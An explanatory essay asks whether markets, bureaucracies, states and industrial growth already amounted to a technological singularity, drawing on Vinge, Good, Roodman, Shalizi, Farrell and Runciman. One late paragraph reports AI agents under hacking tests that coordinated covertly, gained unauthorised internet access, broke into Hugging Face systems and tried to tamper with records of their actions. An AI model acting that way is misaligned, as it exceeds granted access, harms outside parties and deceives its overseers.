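# Has a technological singularity already happened? Markets, bureaucracies and economic growth as earlier runaway processes

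## What would count as a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a period in which change feeds on itself until old habits of living and forecasting no longer apply. Most people who use the phrase mean a future event involving artificial intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A few scholars put the singularity in the past. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) wrote that it has already happened, that people know it as the Industrial Revolution, and that it was over by the close of 1918.

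The two claims may not contradict each other, because "singularity" has at least four meanings, and an event can fit one but not the others.

### Four senses of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in the 1950s, when he recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quotes the remark and adds that von Neumann was apparently thinking of normal progress, without superhuman minds.

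The sense most familiar from discussions of AI is the intelligence explosion, an idea that comes from the British statistician Irving John Good, in a paper that some writers date to 1965 and others to 1966. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the passage that Vinge reproduces, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them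 how to keep it under control.

Vinge adopted this idea and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also made superhuman intelligence the defining condition. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. By that definition steam engines and railways do not qualify, however much they changed. But the intelligence did not have to be a single machine, since one of the routes Vinge listed was a large computer network that "wakes up", together with its users, as a superhumanly intelligent entity. A large number of people joined by a system could therefore count in principle, if the whole were more intelligent than any person in it. Some people see something of this kind in older institutions, and Vinge's definition does not rule that out.

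A finite-time singularity, by contrast, is strictly speaking a property of an equation. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Mora and Amiot, fitted a growth equation to two thousand years of world population. The economist David Roodman recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that the curve fitted remarkably well and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The choice of day suggests that the three were joking. World population growth in fact peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since fallen by half, as Roodman notes in a plainer account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. Nobody expects an infinite number of people or an infinite quantity of goods. The date matters because the equation must stop describing the world at some point before then. A plateau, a collapse or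 some new regime might follow, and the equation cannot be used to predict which.

Economists use the term in a weaker sense, to mean a lasting jump in the growth rate. Robin Hanson set out this sense in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He defines a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by rapid and uneven change. It occurs when the economy moves from one fairly steady growth rate to a much higher one, and it requires neither infinite growth nor intelligent machines. Hanson called the Industrial Revolution an event "worthy of the name".

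The final criterion, for which Vinge is again the main source, is a break in prediction or in human control. He described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not imagine, and he expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Vinge combined the two ideas, but either can occur without the other. Nobody can forecast next month's weather or next year's share prices, and it would be odd to call either a singularity. Loss of control is more serious, because people can no longer stop or steer a process even when they see where it is going. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits. Much of Shalizi's case for a past singularity rests on this loss of control, since he holds that markets and bureaucracies already treat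 people with that kind of indifference.

### A three-part test

Because the term has four meanings, someone who claims that a singularity has already happened can switch between them when challenged. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* offers one way to keep the meaning fixed. It adopts a formula from Ammon Eden and colleagues (2012), in which any singularity hypothesis has three components: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this accelerating growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

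Thorstad uses the formula to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. His quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is supposed to grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement until human destiny rests with machines many times more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker claims about the economy as a separate matter that deserves serious consideration. But the formula isn't specific to machines or to the future, so it is fair to ask anyone who thinks a singularity has already happened for the same three things.

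The first criterion is a measurable quantity, because much of the talk about modernity, such as "everything changed," doesn't specify one. Population and the value of world output both qualify. The power of bureaucracy might too, if someone said how to measure it.

Whether growth is accelerating depends on how its rate is measured. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added, from relative growth, the percentage added. When a quantity goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, its relative growth is constant, because it doubles each time, but the amount added rises. Exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, therefore accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms. The relative measure is the useful one here, because in absolute terms even a savings account earning compound interest at a fixed rate is accelerating, so the test would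 exclude very little.

Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubles every two years, it takes twenty years. Most descriptions of an intelligence explosion therefore assume growth that is faster than exponential. In a model Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

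He adds that the acceleration has to last. Curves that later flatten often accelerate at first. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at rates some models treated as faster than exponential, but the United Nations (2019) expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A forecaster must argue that an acceleration will continue, while a historian can look up when it stopped and then has to decide whether it had gone far enough by then to matter.

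In Thorstad's sources, machines must far exceed humans to count as a singularity, by two or three orders of magnitude in one case and by as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse in another. There is no agreed figure for economies or institutions. The closest is Hanson's observation that each major change in the world economy's growth rate took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. That criterion can at least be checked, although Hanson derived it from the same cases it would be used to judge.

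The formula suits some senses of "singularity" better than others. A lasting jump in growth rate has a clear quantity and a clear discontinuity, but growth accelerates only during the changeover and is steady again afterwards. Loss of control, if it happened, is an obvious enough discontinuity, but someone has to choose a quantity to measure, perhaps the share of important decisions that no person can reverse.

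### Why a feedback loop is not enough

Arguments for a past singularity often start from a feedback loop, a process whose output raises its own input. For example, firms use profits to buy machines that earn more profits, and a larger population has more ideas, which help feed more people. Such loops are real and important, but they do not show that growth is accelerating.

Compound interest shows that a feedback loop can keep growing without its growth rate rising. An account holding 100 dollars at 2% earns 2 dollars in the first year, and that interest then earns interest itself. After 35 years the balance is about 200 dollars and the yearly interest is about 4 dollars. The rate is still 2%, so each further doubling also takes about 35 years.

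One equation covers this case and the explosive ones together. It is the equation that von Foerster and his colleagues used, in the notation of Roodman:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of whatever is growing, t is time, and dy/dt is the amount added per unit of time. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s · y^B. The number s sets the pace, and the exponent B, the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size already reached. As y grows, the growth rate rises if B is above zero, stays the same if B is zero, and falls if B is below zero. The loop is present in all three cases as long as B is above −1, because a larger y then adds a larger absolute amount.

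Suppose that y starts at 1 and s is 2% a year. The time taken by each successive doubling is then as follows.

| B | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years | Growth continues and keeps slowing |
| 0 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | Doubles every 35 years for ever |
| 0.55 | 29 years | 20 years | 13 years | Reaches infinity at about year 91 |
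| 1 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | Reaches infinity at year 50 |

All four start out growing at 2% and would be hard to tell apart for a couple of decades. With B at 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so it is 4% when y reaches 2 and 8% when y reaches 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The infinite series of doublings, 25 years plus 12.5 plus 6.25 and so on, adds up to only 50 years, so the quantity reaches infinity by a definite date. With B at −0.5, the quantity only quadruples in a century, and by then its growth rate has dropped from 2% to 1%.

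The general solution shows where the dividing line falls. Writing y₀ for the starting size, one can rearrange the equation and integrate it to get

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

If B is positive, the right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time y₀^(−B)/(s·B), when y becomes infinite. With the numbers above, that time is 1/(0.02 × 1) = 50 years for B = 1 and 1/(0.02 × 0.55) ≈ 91 years for B = 0.55. If B is negative, the right-hand side grows and never reaches zero. The case B = 0 has to be solved separately and gives ordinary exponential growth. Any positive B therefore produces a finite-time singularity, though a small B delays it.

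Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for the world economy since 10,000 BCE. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), which is sceptical of long-run acceleration, mostly tested whether B equals 1. Roodman replied in a comment that the important question is whether B exceeds 0. The word "hyperbolic" caused part of the confusion. Strictly, it describes only the case B = 1, but many writers, including Thorstad, use it for any growth that reaches infinity in finite time. "Superexponential" is the safer term for all growth with B above zero.

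The same equation can describe the lasting jump in growth rate if B stays at zero and s rises. An economy that doubles every 900 years grows at just under 0.08% a year, and one that doubles every 15 years grows at about 4.7%. Moving from the first rate to the second would be an enormous change, but it would involve no finite-time singularity. A feedback loop is therefore compatible with slowing, steady or explosive growth, and anyone who infers a runaway process from a feedback loop still has to show that B was positive or that something raised s.

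### The Industrial Revolution and the size of the world economy

Most claims about a past singularity concern the Industrial Revolution, the shift from farming and handicraft to machines, factories and fossil fuels that began in Britain in the eighteenth century and then spread. In *As Cosma Shalizi says the singularity*, the economic historian Brad DeLong takes up Shalizi's idea and divides what followed into two stages: a British stage, from about 1750 to 1870, that opened up the possibilities, and a second stage, from 1870 to 2010, that set the patterns into which the human world is likely to grow.

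Before then, nearly everyone was poor. *Global income is rising*, published by HumanProgress, reports estimates by Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose work underlies most such figures. He put average world income at about 800 dollars a year in the year 1 and about 1,140 in 1800, at 2011 prices, a gain of some 40% in eighteen centuries. Skeletal evidence also suggests that living standards barely improved. An essay published by Equitable Growth finds no consistent trend in human height between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age, and describes malnutrition severe enough to stunt growth as the dominant experience throughout. When food production increased, the additional food mostly supported a larger population.

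The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), which counts only the value added at each stage of production, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. Statisticians correct for inflation and for differences in the cost of living so that years and countries can be compared. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* gives the results in "international dollars", a notional currency that buys the same amount everywhere. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards. For earlier years, it works backwards from the 1990 figure using growth rates from two databases in Maddison's tradition, one for 1820 to 1990 and the other for the years before 1820.

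Roodman's series goes back further. In 1990 dollars, it puts world product at about 1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, 741 billion in 1820 and 73.6 trillion in 2019. These figures imply that world product doubled about every 1,300 years on average before 1820 and about every 30 years since. Hanson, using DeLong's series, finds a sharper contrast, with doubling times of about 900 years in the farming era and 15 years in recent times. One difference is that DeLong multiplied growth after 1800 by an extra factor of four to account for better and more varied goods that ordinary price statistics miss. Roodman left out this adjustment, arguing that goods had also improved between 800 and 1800 and nobody knows by how much.

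The early figures are very unreliable. The 1.6 billion dollars for 10,000 BCE is the product of two guesses, a population of 4 million and 400 dollars per person, which is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population history is the standard source, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman borrows error ranges for historical population from a database built for climate modelling: plus or minus 1% for the year 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1, and 100% for 10,000 BCE, a range that includes zero. Garfinkel traced one widely used set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE, to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

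Income per person is harder to estimate, because there are no data for most of the past. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, identifies only two serious attempts at a long-run world series, one by DeLong and the other by Maddison and his successors. DeLong noticed that population growth and income moved together in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and used that relationship to infer incomes back to a million years ago. Roodman doubts that the relationship holds so far outside that period, and the one available check also casts doubt on this. For the years 1 to 1000, DeLong's method shows average income rising from 404 to 494 dollars, while Maddison's later estimates show it falling slightly, from 467 to 453.

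Roodman's own method has a similar weakness. He assumes that income rose and fell with population between the few dates that Maddison covers before 1500. His series therefore shows income dipping between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think that the survivors in Europe grew richer. Even nineteenth-century estimates conflict. *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* (Capital as Power) compares rival figures for Britain and the United States, two of the best documented countries, and finds that the choice of estimates changes which country appears to be gaining on the other.

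Despite the doubts about the ancient data, it is clear that growth sped up greatly. Halving or doubling the figure for 10,000 BCE moves the average doubling time before 1820 between roughly 1,200 and 1,500 years, which is still at least forty times the 30-year doubling time that followed. Garfinkel, who doubts the ancient data, is confident that growth rates rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But the data are too unreliable to establish the pattern of growth before then, so they can't support an argument that depends on whether the world economy was already accelerating in the Bronze Age.

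### The candidates

Writers who see a precedent for a technological singularity disagree about what ran away. Some point to impersonal systems such as markets and government offices, some to organisations that act almost like persons, and others to money or the number of people. Each candidate has its own quantity to measure and a sense of "singularity" that it might meet.

| Candidate | Quantity that would have to accelerate | Sense of "singularity" claimed |
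|---|---|---|
| Markets and bureaucracies | The share of life that prices, rules and records govern | Loss of prediction and control; lasting jump in growth rate |
| States and corporations | The share of decisions that organisations make, and their skill at making them | Loss of control; intelligence explosion, if organisations improve themselves |
| Capital | The stock of machines, buildings and funds that owners reinvest | Finite-time singularity, if growth speeds up with size; loss of control |
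| Population and ideas | The number of people, and what they produce | Finite-time singularity; lasting jump in growth rate |

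## Did industrial markets and bureaucracies already bring one about?

Cosma Shalizi argued that industrial markets and bureaucracies had already brought about a singularity in a post of about 300 words on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth, in November 2010. He opened the post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, by calling the idea "yet another semi-crank pet notion", one he had held for years and was sharing only because a novel, *The Half-Made World*, had reminded him of it. (In physics, a "past light-cone" is all the events that could have influenced the present.) The post contains no data. Shalizi lists six things that people expect of a singularity and writes "Check" after each. Most concern the loss of prediction and control, and one concerns growth.

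### The six criteria

A list like this can be too easy to satisfy. If the spread of farming or the rise of a large empire also meets the criteria, then Shalizi has described great upheavals in general, and the list gives no special reason to call the nineteenth century a singularity.

Shalizi's first criterion is technology that grew exponentially, yet so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it. Industrial growth fits the first part, since a world economy that doubles every 30 years grows tenfold in a century. Shalizi names no such genius, but the economist William Stanley Jevons could serve as an example. In 1865 he projected that Britain would be burning about 2.6 billion tons of coal a year by 1961, but British coal output peaked in 1913 at under 300 million tons. The farming era fits this criterion much less well. At Hanson's farming-era pace of one doubling in 900 years,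 the economy grew by about 8% a century. DeLong observes that before 1800 it worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning, so a forecaster who predicted more of the same would usually have been right.

The disorienting transformation of human life is also easy to document. DeLong points out that typical people have always hunted, farmed, herded, spun, dug and built, but that in the richest regions only a small and shrinking minority now do this work, most of them by controlling machines. The change was far from complete when he wrote in 2013, when only a tenth of humanity lived in countries with income per head above 20,000 dollars. But farming transformed life at least as thoroughly, changing what people ate, where they lived, what they could own and how much forest remained. It took thousands of years to spread, so few people can have seen their way of life transformed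 within a lifetime. Conquest could be much quicker. The Spanish, and the epidemics that came with them, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires within a few decades, but that upheaval was confined to the Americas. Industrialisation was both fast and, eventually, worldwide. Shalizi's wording doesn't include that combination, but he needs it to set industrialisation apart from farming and conquest.

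He presumably has railways, steamships and the telegraph in mind when he writes of the end of "age-old constraints of space and time". News took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by ship, but only minutes by cable after 1866. The Persian, Roman and Mongol empires ran relays of horses, which outpaced any single rider but could go no faster than a horse. Beacons and semaphores were quicker, but they could carry only short signals in good weather. Writing is a stronger precedent, because it lets people learn from the dead. Even so, no earlier empire had anything like a telegraph network, and this is probably the criterion the nineteenth century meets most clearly.

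The fusion of humanity and machines is the hardest to assess, because Shalizi gives no example in the post and doesn't say how close the fusion has to be. He may have had in mind factory hands who worked at the pace of a steam engine, but a ploughman also depends on his plough. Vinge's standard was stricter, since he imagined links between people and computers so intimate that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. A power loom made weavers more productive but not more intelligent.

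Shalizi next lists "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control", which he identifies as the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private. He calls them "the coldest of all cold monsters", Nietzsche's phrase for the state, and says they treat people like straw dogs, the ritual figures that ancient Chinese worshippers threw away after use. Before these systems, according to the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) in *Shoggoths amongst us*, most people bought and sold in local markets where everyone knew everyone else, and the few who worked for a government usually got their jobs through kinship, marriage or long acquaintance. Local markets then merged into a single market system, and states came to run on general rules and categories.

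Markets and bureaucracies gained size and reach in the nineteenth century, but they have strong older precedents. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy, and write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". DeLong, in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, traces the pattern back to the bureaucracy of the Roman Empire. Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* praises the idea of an industrial singularity but doubts that it should start only two centuries ago, and a reader proposed religions as much older examples.

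Shalizi's last criterion is that these networks have an implacable drive to expand and to draw in more of the world. He chose "drive" because he thought "agenda" and "purpose" were too human for systems that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". Farming societies also expanded, taking over most of the land that foragers could not defend. So did Rome and the Mongols, though their empires eventually shrank. Markets have also lost ground at times, most dramatically when the Soviet Union suppressed most private trade, but there a bureaucracy replaced them.

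Farming or a large empire therefore meets about half the criteria on the list, and the nineteenth century stands out mainly for the speed of its growth and its communications. Shalizi ends by asking why science fiction still sets the singularity in the future. He borrows Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva flies at dusk to suggest that people understand an age only as it ends. He also suggests that the stories are half-remembered dreams of a singularity that has already happened.

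### When did it end?

In Shalizi's 2010 post, the singularity was over by the close of 1918. DeLong took up the idea in 2013, and when he later reposted his piece, he dated "the real singularity" to 1776–1914. He added that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. His version leaves out Shalizi's cold monsters and deals with work and scarcity, and with how economic change, once so slow that a historian needed some 500 years to see it, became the driving force of a single century. In *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason endorsed Shalizi's text almost word for word, although he thought "capital" more precise than "self-regulating market system". He also argued that innovation over the previous fifty years had been slower than in any comparable period since the late eighteenth century, as one would expect if the singularity had ended.

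In June 2023 Farrell and Shalizi published *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay in The Economist. It responded to a popular internet joke that compared large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to shoggoths, shapeless monsters in an H. P. Lovecraft story that were created as servants and rebelled against their makers. The essay argued that people had lived for centuries among shoggoths called the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy, and that the true singularity "began at least two centuries ago". It no longer gave an end date or said that the singularity had finished.

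Farrell made the change explicit in 2025 in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a post for his newsletter Programmable Mutter. He was writing about a dispute over AI's future. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted superhuman AI within a few years, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Farrell proposed that readers "dump" the 1918 claim and think of themselves as living in the middle of a "Slow Singularity" in which mechanised workshops, electrification, computers and AI are successive steps. *AI as Social Technology*, by Farrell and Shalizi, published in May 2026 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, calls the whole process the Long Industrial Revolution and treats AI as another stage of it.

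The later dating fits the evidence better, since world population growth did not peak until 1968 and DeLong's second stage of industrialisation runs to 2010. But it makes the singularity look less like an episode, which can be compared with what came before and after it, and more like an era. The transformation has lasted over two hundred years, with no end in sight, and people have had eight or so generations to adapt to it. The later dating also weakens the joke in the original post. If the singularity is still going on, science-fiction writers were not entirely wrong to set it in the future.

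### How people build systems that no one can grasp

The later texts add a mechanism, which Farrell and Shalizi take from Herbert Simon. Simon worked across economics, political science and computer science, and his constant theme was the gap between a complicated world and people's limited minds. He thought that people usually lack the information and mental capacity to find the best available option, though economists often assume that they do find it. Instead they "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. They also build institutions that collect knowledge from many limited minds and direct attention to what matters.

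Such institutions depend on what Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings, summaries that keep a few features of something complex and discard the rest. The practice is older than humanity. Macaques exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough shared picture of who would beat whom in a fight. A macaque can then decide whether to fight or give way without remembering every past encounter. People in a village can manage with gossip and reputation, which are richer versions of the same thing. Gossip fails when millions of strangers have to deal with one another, so people developed markets, bureaucracies and democracies. Farrell and Shalizi call these "social technologies", systematic means of organising relations among people.

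A price is the simplest case. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy uses is scattered among countless people, much of it unwritten, and that no one person could hold it all. Farrell uses the example of car batteries. A battery manufacturer needs to know what lithium costs, but not how miners extract it, and a carmaker needs to know only what the battery costs. If a large mine floods, the price of lithium rises, and manufacturers on other continents use less of it or look for substitutes, although most of them never hear about the flood.

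Prices and other summary numbers also omit things that matter. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a Science article that Shalizi co-wrote, mentions the damage from carbon emissions, which market prices leave out unless a government adds it through a tax. The article also blames the 2008 financial crisis partly on central banks, which watched a handful of key variables while instability built up in the housing market.

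For bureaucracy, Farrell and Shalizi draw on James Scott, an anthropologist with anarchist sympathies who was critical of states. Scott described how officials replaced detailed local knowledge with simplified categories that made a population "legible", so that the state could count, tax and organise it. He accepted that large liberal democracies need this, but he also documented the harm done when rulers trusted their categories over actual conditions. Farrell and Shalizi cite Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

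In a democracy, elections, censuses and opinion polls similarly reduce the views of millions of people to a result or a percentage. Nobody can see everything these summaries condense, which is why Farrell describes such systems as incomprehensible to any individual. This claim is more exact than the 2010 post's talk of monsters, and it explains how a system can be beyond anyone's understanding without having a mind.

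### The Chicago grain grades

The best worked example in the 2026 paper comes from *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), William Cronon's history of Chicago. Nineteenth-century merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that they could trade it nationally. Buyers could then order grain by grade without travelling to inspect it, and honest buyers and sellers both benefited from knowing what they were trading.

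The grades were crude, however, and the owners of grain elevators, the large storehouses where farmers sold their crops, profited by mixing grain of different grades. In a made-up example, inspectors score grain out of 100. Grain that scores 60 or more is first grade and sells for 1 dollar a bushel, and anything lower is second grade and sells for 80 cents. An elevator owner buys one bushel that scores 70 and another that scores 55, for 1.80 dollars in all. Mixed together they score 62.5, so both bushels count as first grade and sell for 2 dollars. The owner has made 20 cents without improving the grain. Farmers were paid by grade alone, so one whose crop scored 55 got the same price as one whose crop scored 30.

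Farmers could tell they were losing money, but according to Farrell and Shalizi, they had trouble organising against the system because it looked technical and the unfairness was hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect citizens to have similar trouble describing what AI does to them when officials rely on it, since people may have no words for the details that an AI model drops.

The grain grades are mixed evidence for a singularity in the sense of lost control. They show how a useful simplification can harm people who cannot see how it works. But the winners in Chicago were identifiable businessmen who fully understood the system, so the advantage they took was a human one. Farmers also gained some protection when Illinois began to regulate its grain warehouses in the 1870s, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the state's power to limit what the elevators charged.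 Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues list later remedies of the same kind, including deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and stress that people obtained them only through long effort.

### Which sense of "singularity" does this meet?

Shalizi's first criterion is exponential growth, which corresponds to a scale effect of zero in the growth equation, so nothing on his list implies a finite-time singularity. World output may have grown superexponentially for part of the period, but he doesn't claim that it did or propose a quantity to measure.

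The Industrial Revolution was a lasting jump in the growth rate, but it is less clear that markets and bureaucracies caused it. Farrell and Shalizi complain that economic historians have studied steam and electricity more closely than the institutions that allowed people to use them on a large scale, which seems fair. Yet in the Science article, they and their co-authors describe print, markets and bureaucracies as both causes and effects of the changes in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Nobody in this literature tries to separate cause from effect, and a sceptic could accept all the facts about how markets and bureaucracies worked and still attribute most of the growth to coal.

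DeLong's reply to the Economist essay makes the starting date look arbitrary as well. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, he argues that by 750,000 years ago human ancestors already formed an "anthology intelligence", a group whose members could each draw on what any other member or an ancestor had learned. Language, writing and printing later extended it. The market economy and bureaucracy come near the end of his long list of ways to organise a society, after entries such as gift exchange and honour. His one substantial criticism was that Farrell and Shalizi were too gloomy. He wrote that fear of these systems is a third of the story, and that the rest is how they make people collectively far more productive and intelligent. Farrell answered that he and Shalizi agree that people cannot do without them.

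The largest gap is the intelligence explosion, which is central to Good's and Vinge's idea. None of the six criteria requires machines that design better machines, and Shalizi says that his systems are not intelligent in the ordinary sense. Feedback alone is not enough. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that older technologies had feedback loops too, as when better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. They think AI might differ in the share of the work it would do. As AI systems replace human researchers in more tasks, each advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one. They judge that the gains are not yet large enough for progress to run away. The nineteenth century was not close by that standard, because ledgers and price lists helped people to organise better firms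 and offices but did not replace them as designers.

One way around the difficulty is to redefine "intelligence explosion". Evans, who also co-wrote the Science article, and his two colleagues argue that every earlier explosion of intelligence was social. Primates became cleverer as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that knowledge into lasting institutions. They think AI will follow the same route, through large mixed societies of people and machines rather than one giant mind. This history is plausible, but its steps are many thousands of years apart, and they don't show that each step sped up the next. Evans and his colleagues also deny that intelligence is a single quantity that can be more or less than human. If they are right, Good's comparison between machine and human intelligence is badly framed,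 and so is any claim that intelligence has already exploded.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, hold that AI is the first means of doing cognitive work outside the human body on a large scale. The only comparable moment, in their view, is the early Industrial Revolution, when steam engines did the same for mechanical work. They were not answering Farrell and Shalizi, but the two positions conflict. A market does compute something that no participant computes, but Schneier and Sanders seem to be right insofar as all the thinking that goes into it takes place in the heads of buyers and sellers, just as a ministry's takes place in the heads of its clerks.

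The argument is strongest on the remaining point, the loss of control. Nobody directs the world market, and a person who loses a job to it has nobody to appeal to. But Vinge described a runaway beyond any hope of control, and Farrell and Shalizi don't believe that of markets or bureaucracies. In the Economist essay they write that people win some freedom by using these systems against each other, as when officials restrain markets and voters hold officials to account. People who can do that have lost only part of their control.

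### Does it matter that nobody intended it?

Farrell and Shalizi answer the complaint that their singularity lacks a superhuman mind by saying that the AI singularity lacks one too. They write that markets and bureaucracies have nothing that could reasonably be called intentions, and that current AI doesn't either. People have always been tempted to think otherwise, and speak of what "the market" wants. The political theorist David Runciman goes further and treats states and corporations as artificial agents in their own right. Farrell compares this apparent agency to a Ouija board, on which many hands push the pointer and a spirit seems to be spelling out words.

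On this view, an LLM is the same kind of thing as a price or a census. It condenses the statistical patterns in an enormous body of training text into a form people can use. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants. William Cullerne Bown objected that LLMs differ from markets, which produce a single number, and from elections, which pick a winner. Farrell replied in his 2025 post that bureaucracies produce classification systems, which have many uses, as LLMs do.

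*Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, an essay in the American magazine Compact, agrees with the 2026 paper and tries to explain why so many people see a mind in the machine. It points out that three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence kept people involved, among them biological improvement of the brain. The fourth, the independent superhuman machine, still dominates discussion. The essay attributes this to what Marxists call fetishism, the habit of mistaking a relation between people for a property of a thing. That may well be true of some enthusiasts, but explaining why people hold a belief does not settle whether it is false.

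Events have also challenged the argument from intention. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were supposed to complete tests of their hacking ability, each in isolation. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This shows that software can pursue a result well outside the task its operators set, though it doesn't prove that the agents had intentions. It also shows that intention may matter less than Farrell and Shalizi suggest. Their own case against markets is that a system can do great harm without meaning to, so they should find this easy to accept. Some writers now leave intention out altogether. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) counts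 widely used LLMs as social actors under an old sociological definition that covers anything whose behaviour influences the behaviour of others.

In 2023 a Language Log reader who signed himself Seth raised what may be the most damaging objection, that the AI people fear would go on existing without humanity, whereas markets, bureaucracies and democracies would vanish if people did. Another reader replied that the whole point of the shoggoth comparison was to deny that any such AI was coming. Yet Shalizi himself had noted the difference that summer in *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023), where he wrote that markets, corporations and states do more than consume the products of human intelligence, because they "actually run on human beings". Clerks can therefore bring an office to a halt by refusing orders, and workers or customers can do the same to a firm by striking or no longer buying.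 DeLong, who calls markets and bureaucracies "slow AI", draws much the same contrast, describing the new systems as fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous.

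## Are states and corporations machines to which people already gave up control?

States and corporations operate through people, but some writers regard them as machines that make their own decisions and have their own aims. David Runciman develops this idea most fully in *The Handover: How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs* (2023). Here "singularity" means the loss of control. Economic growth matters to the argument only as something these organisations helped to bring about, so the argument doesn't depend on whether growth was ever faster than exponential.

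### Runciman's two singularities

Runciman's First Singularity is the transformation of human life that followed the spread of modern states and corporations. He dates the modern state to the seventeenth century and the modern corporation to the eighteenth and nineteenth. In the past two centuries, he writes, economic growth took off, life expectancy more than doubled, and education and leisure were no longer limited to an elite. The Second Singularity would be a comparable transformation by thinking machines, and he leaves open whether it will happen.

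Reviewers have described Runciman's first singularity differently. The Irish Times (2023) presented it as the stage at which science gave people power over nature, in a scheme borrowed from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *The Handover*, described it as the phase in which machines do people's work. Both descriptions make it sound like another name for the Industrial Revolution. In his introduction, Runciman identifies the machines as states and corporations. He treats the Industrial Revolution as one of several names that other people give to the change, along with capitalism, globalisation and luck.

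Runciman has to explain why he starts the story so late, since the Roman Republic and Empire lasted longer than any state that exists today, and the Catholic Church has been a corporate body for two thousand years. He replies that ancient Rome was not a robot, because people found it very hard to transplant such a system from one place to another. He argues that modern states and corporations follow a blueprint that works almost anywhere, and his examples are Denmark and South Korea, two prosperous countries with little else in common.

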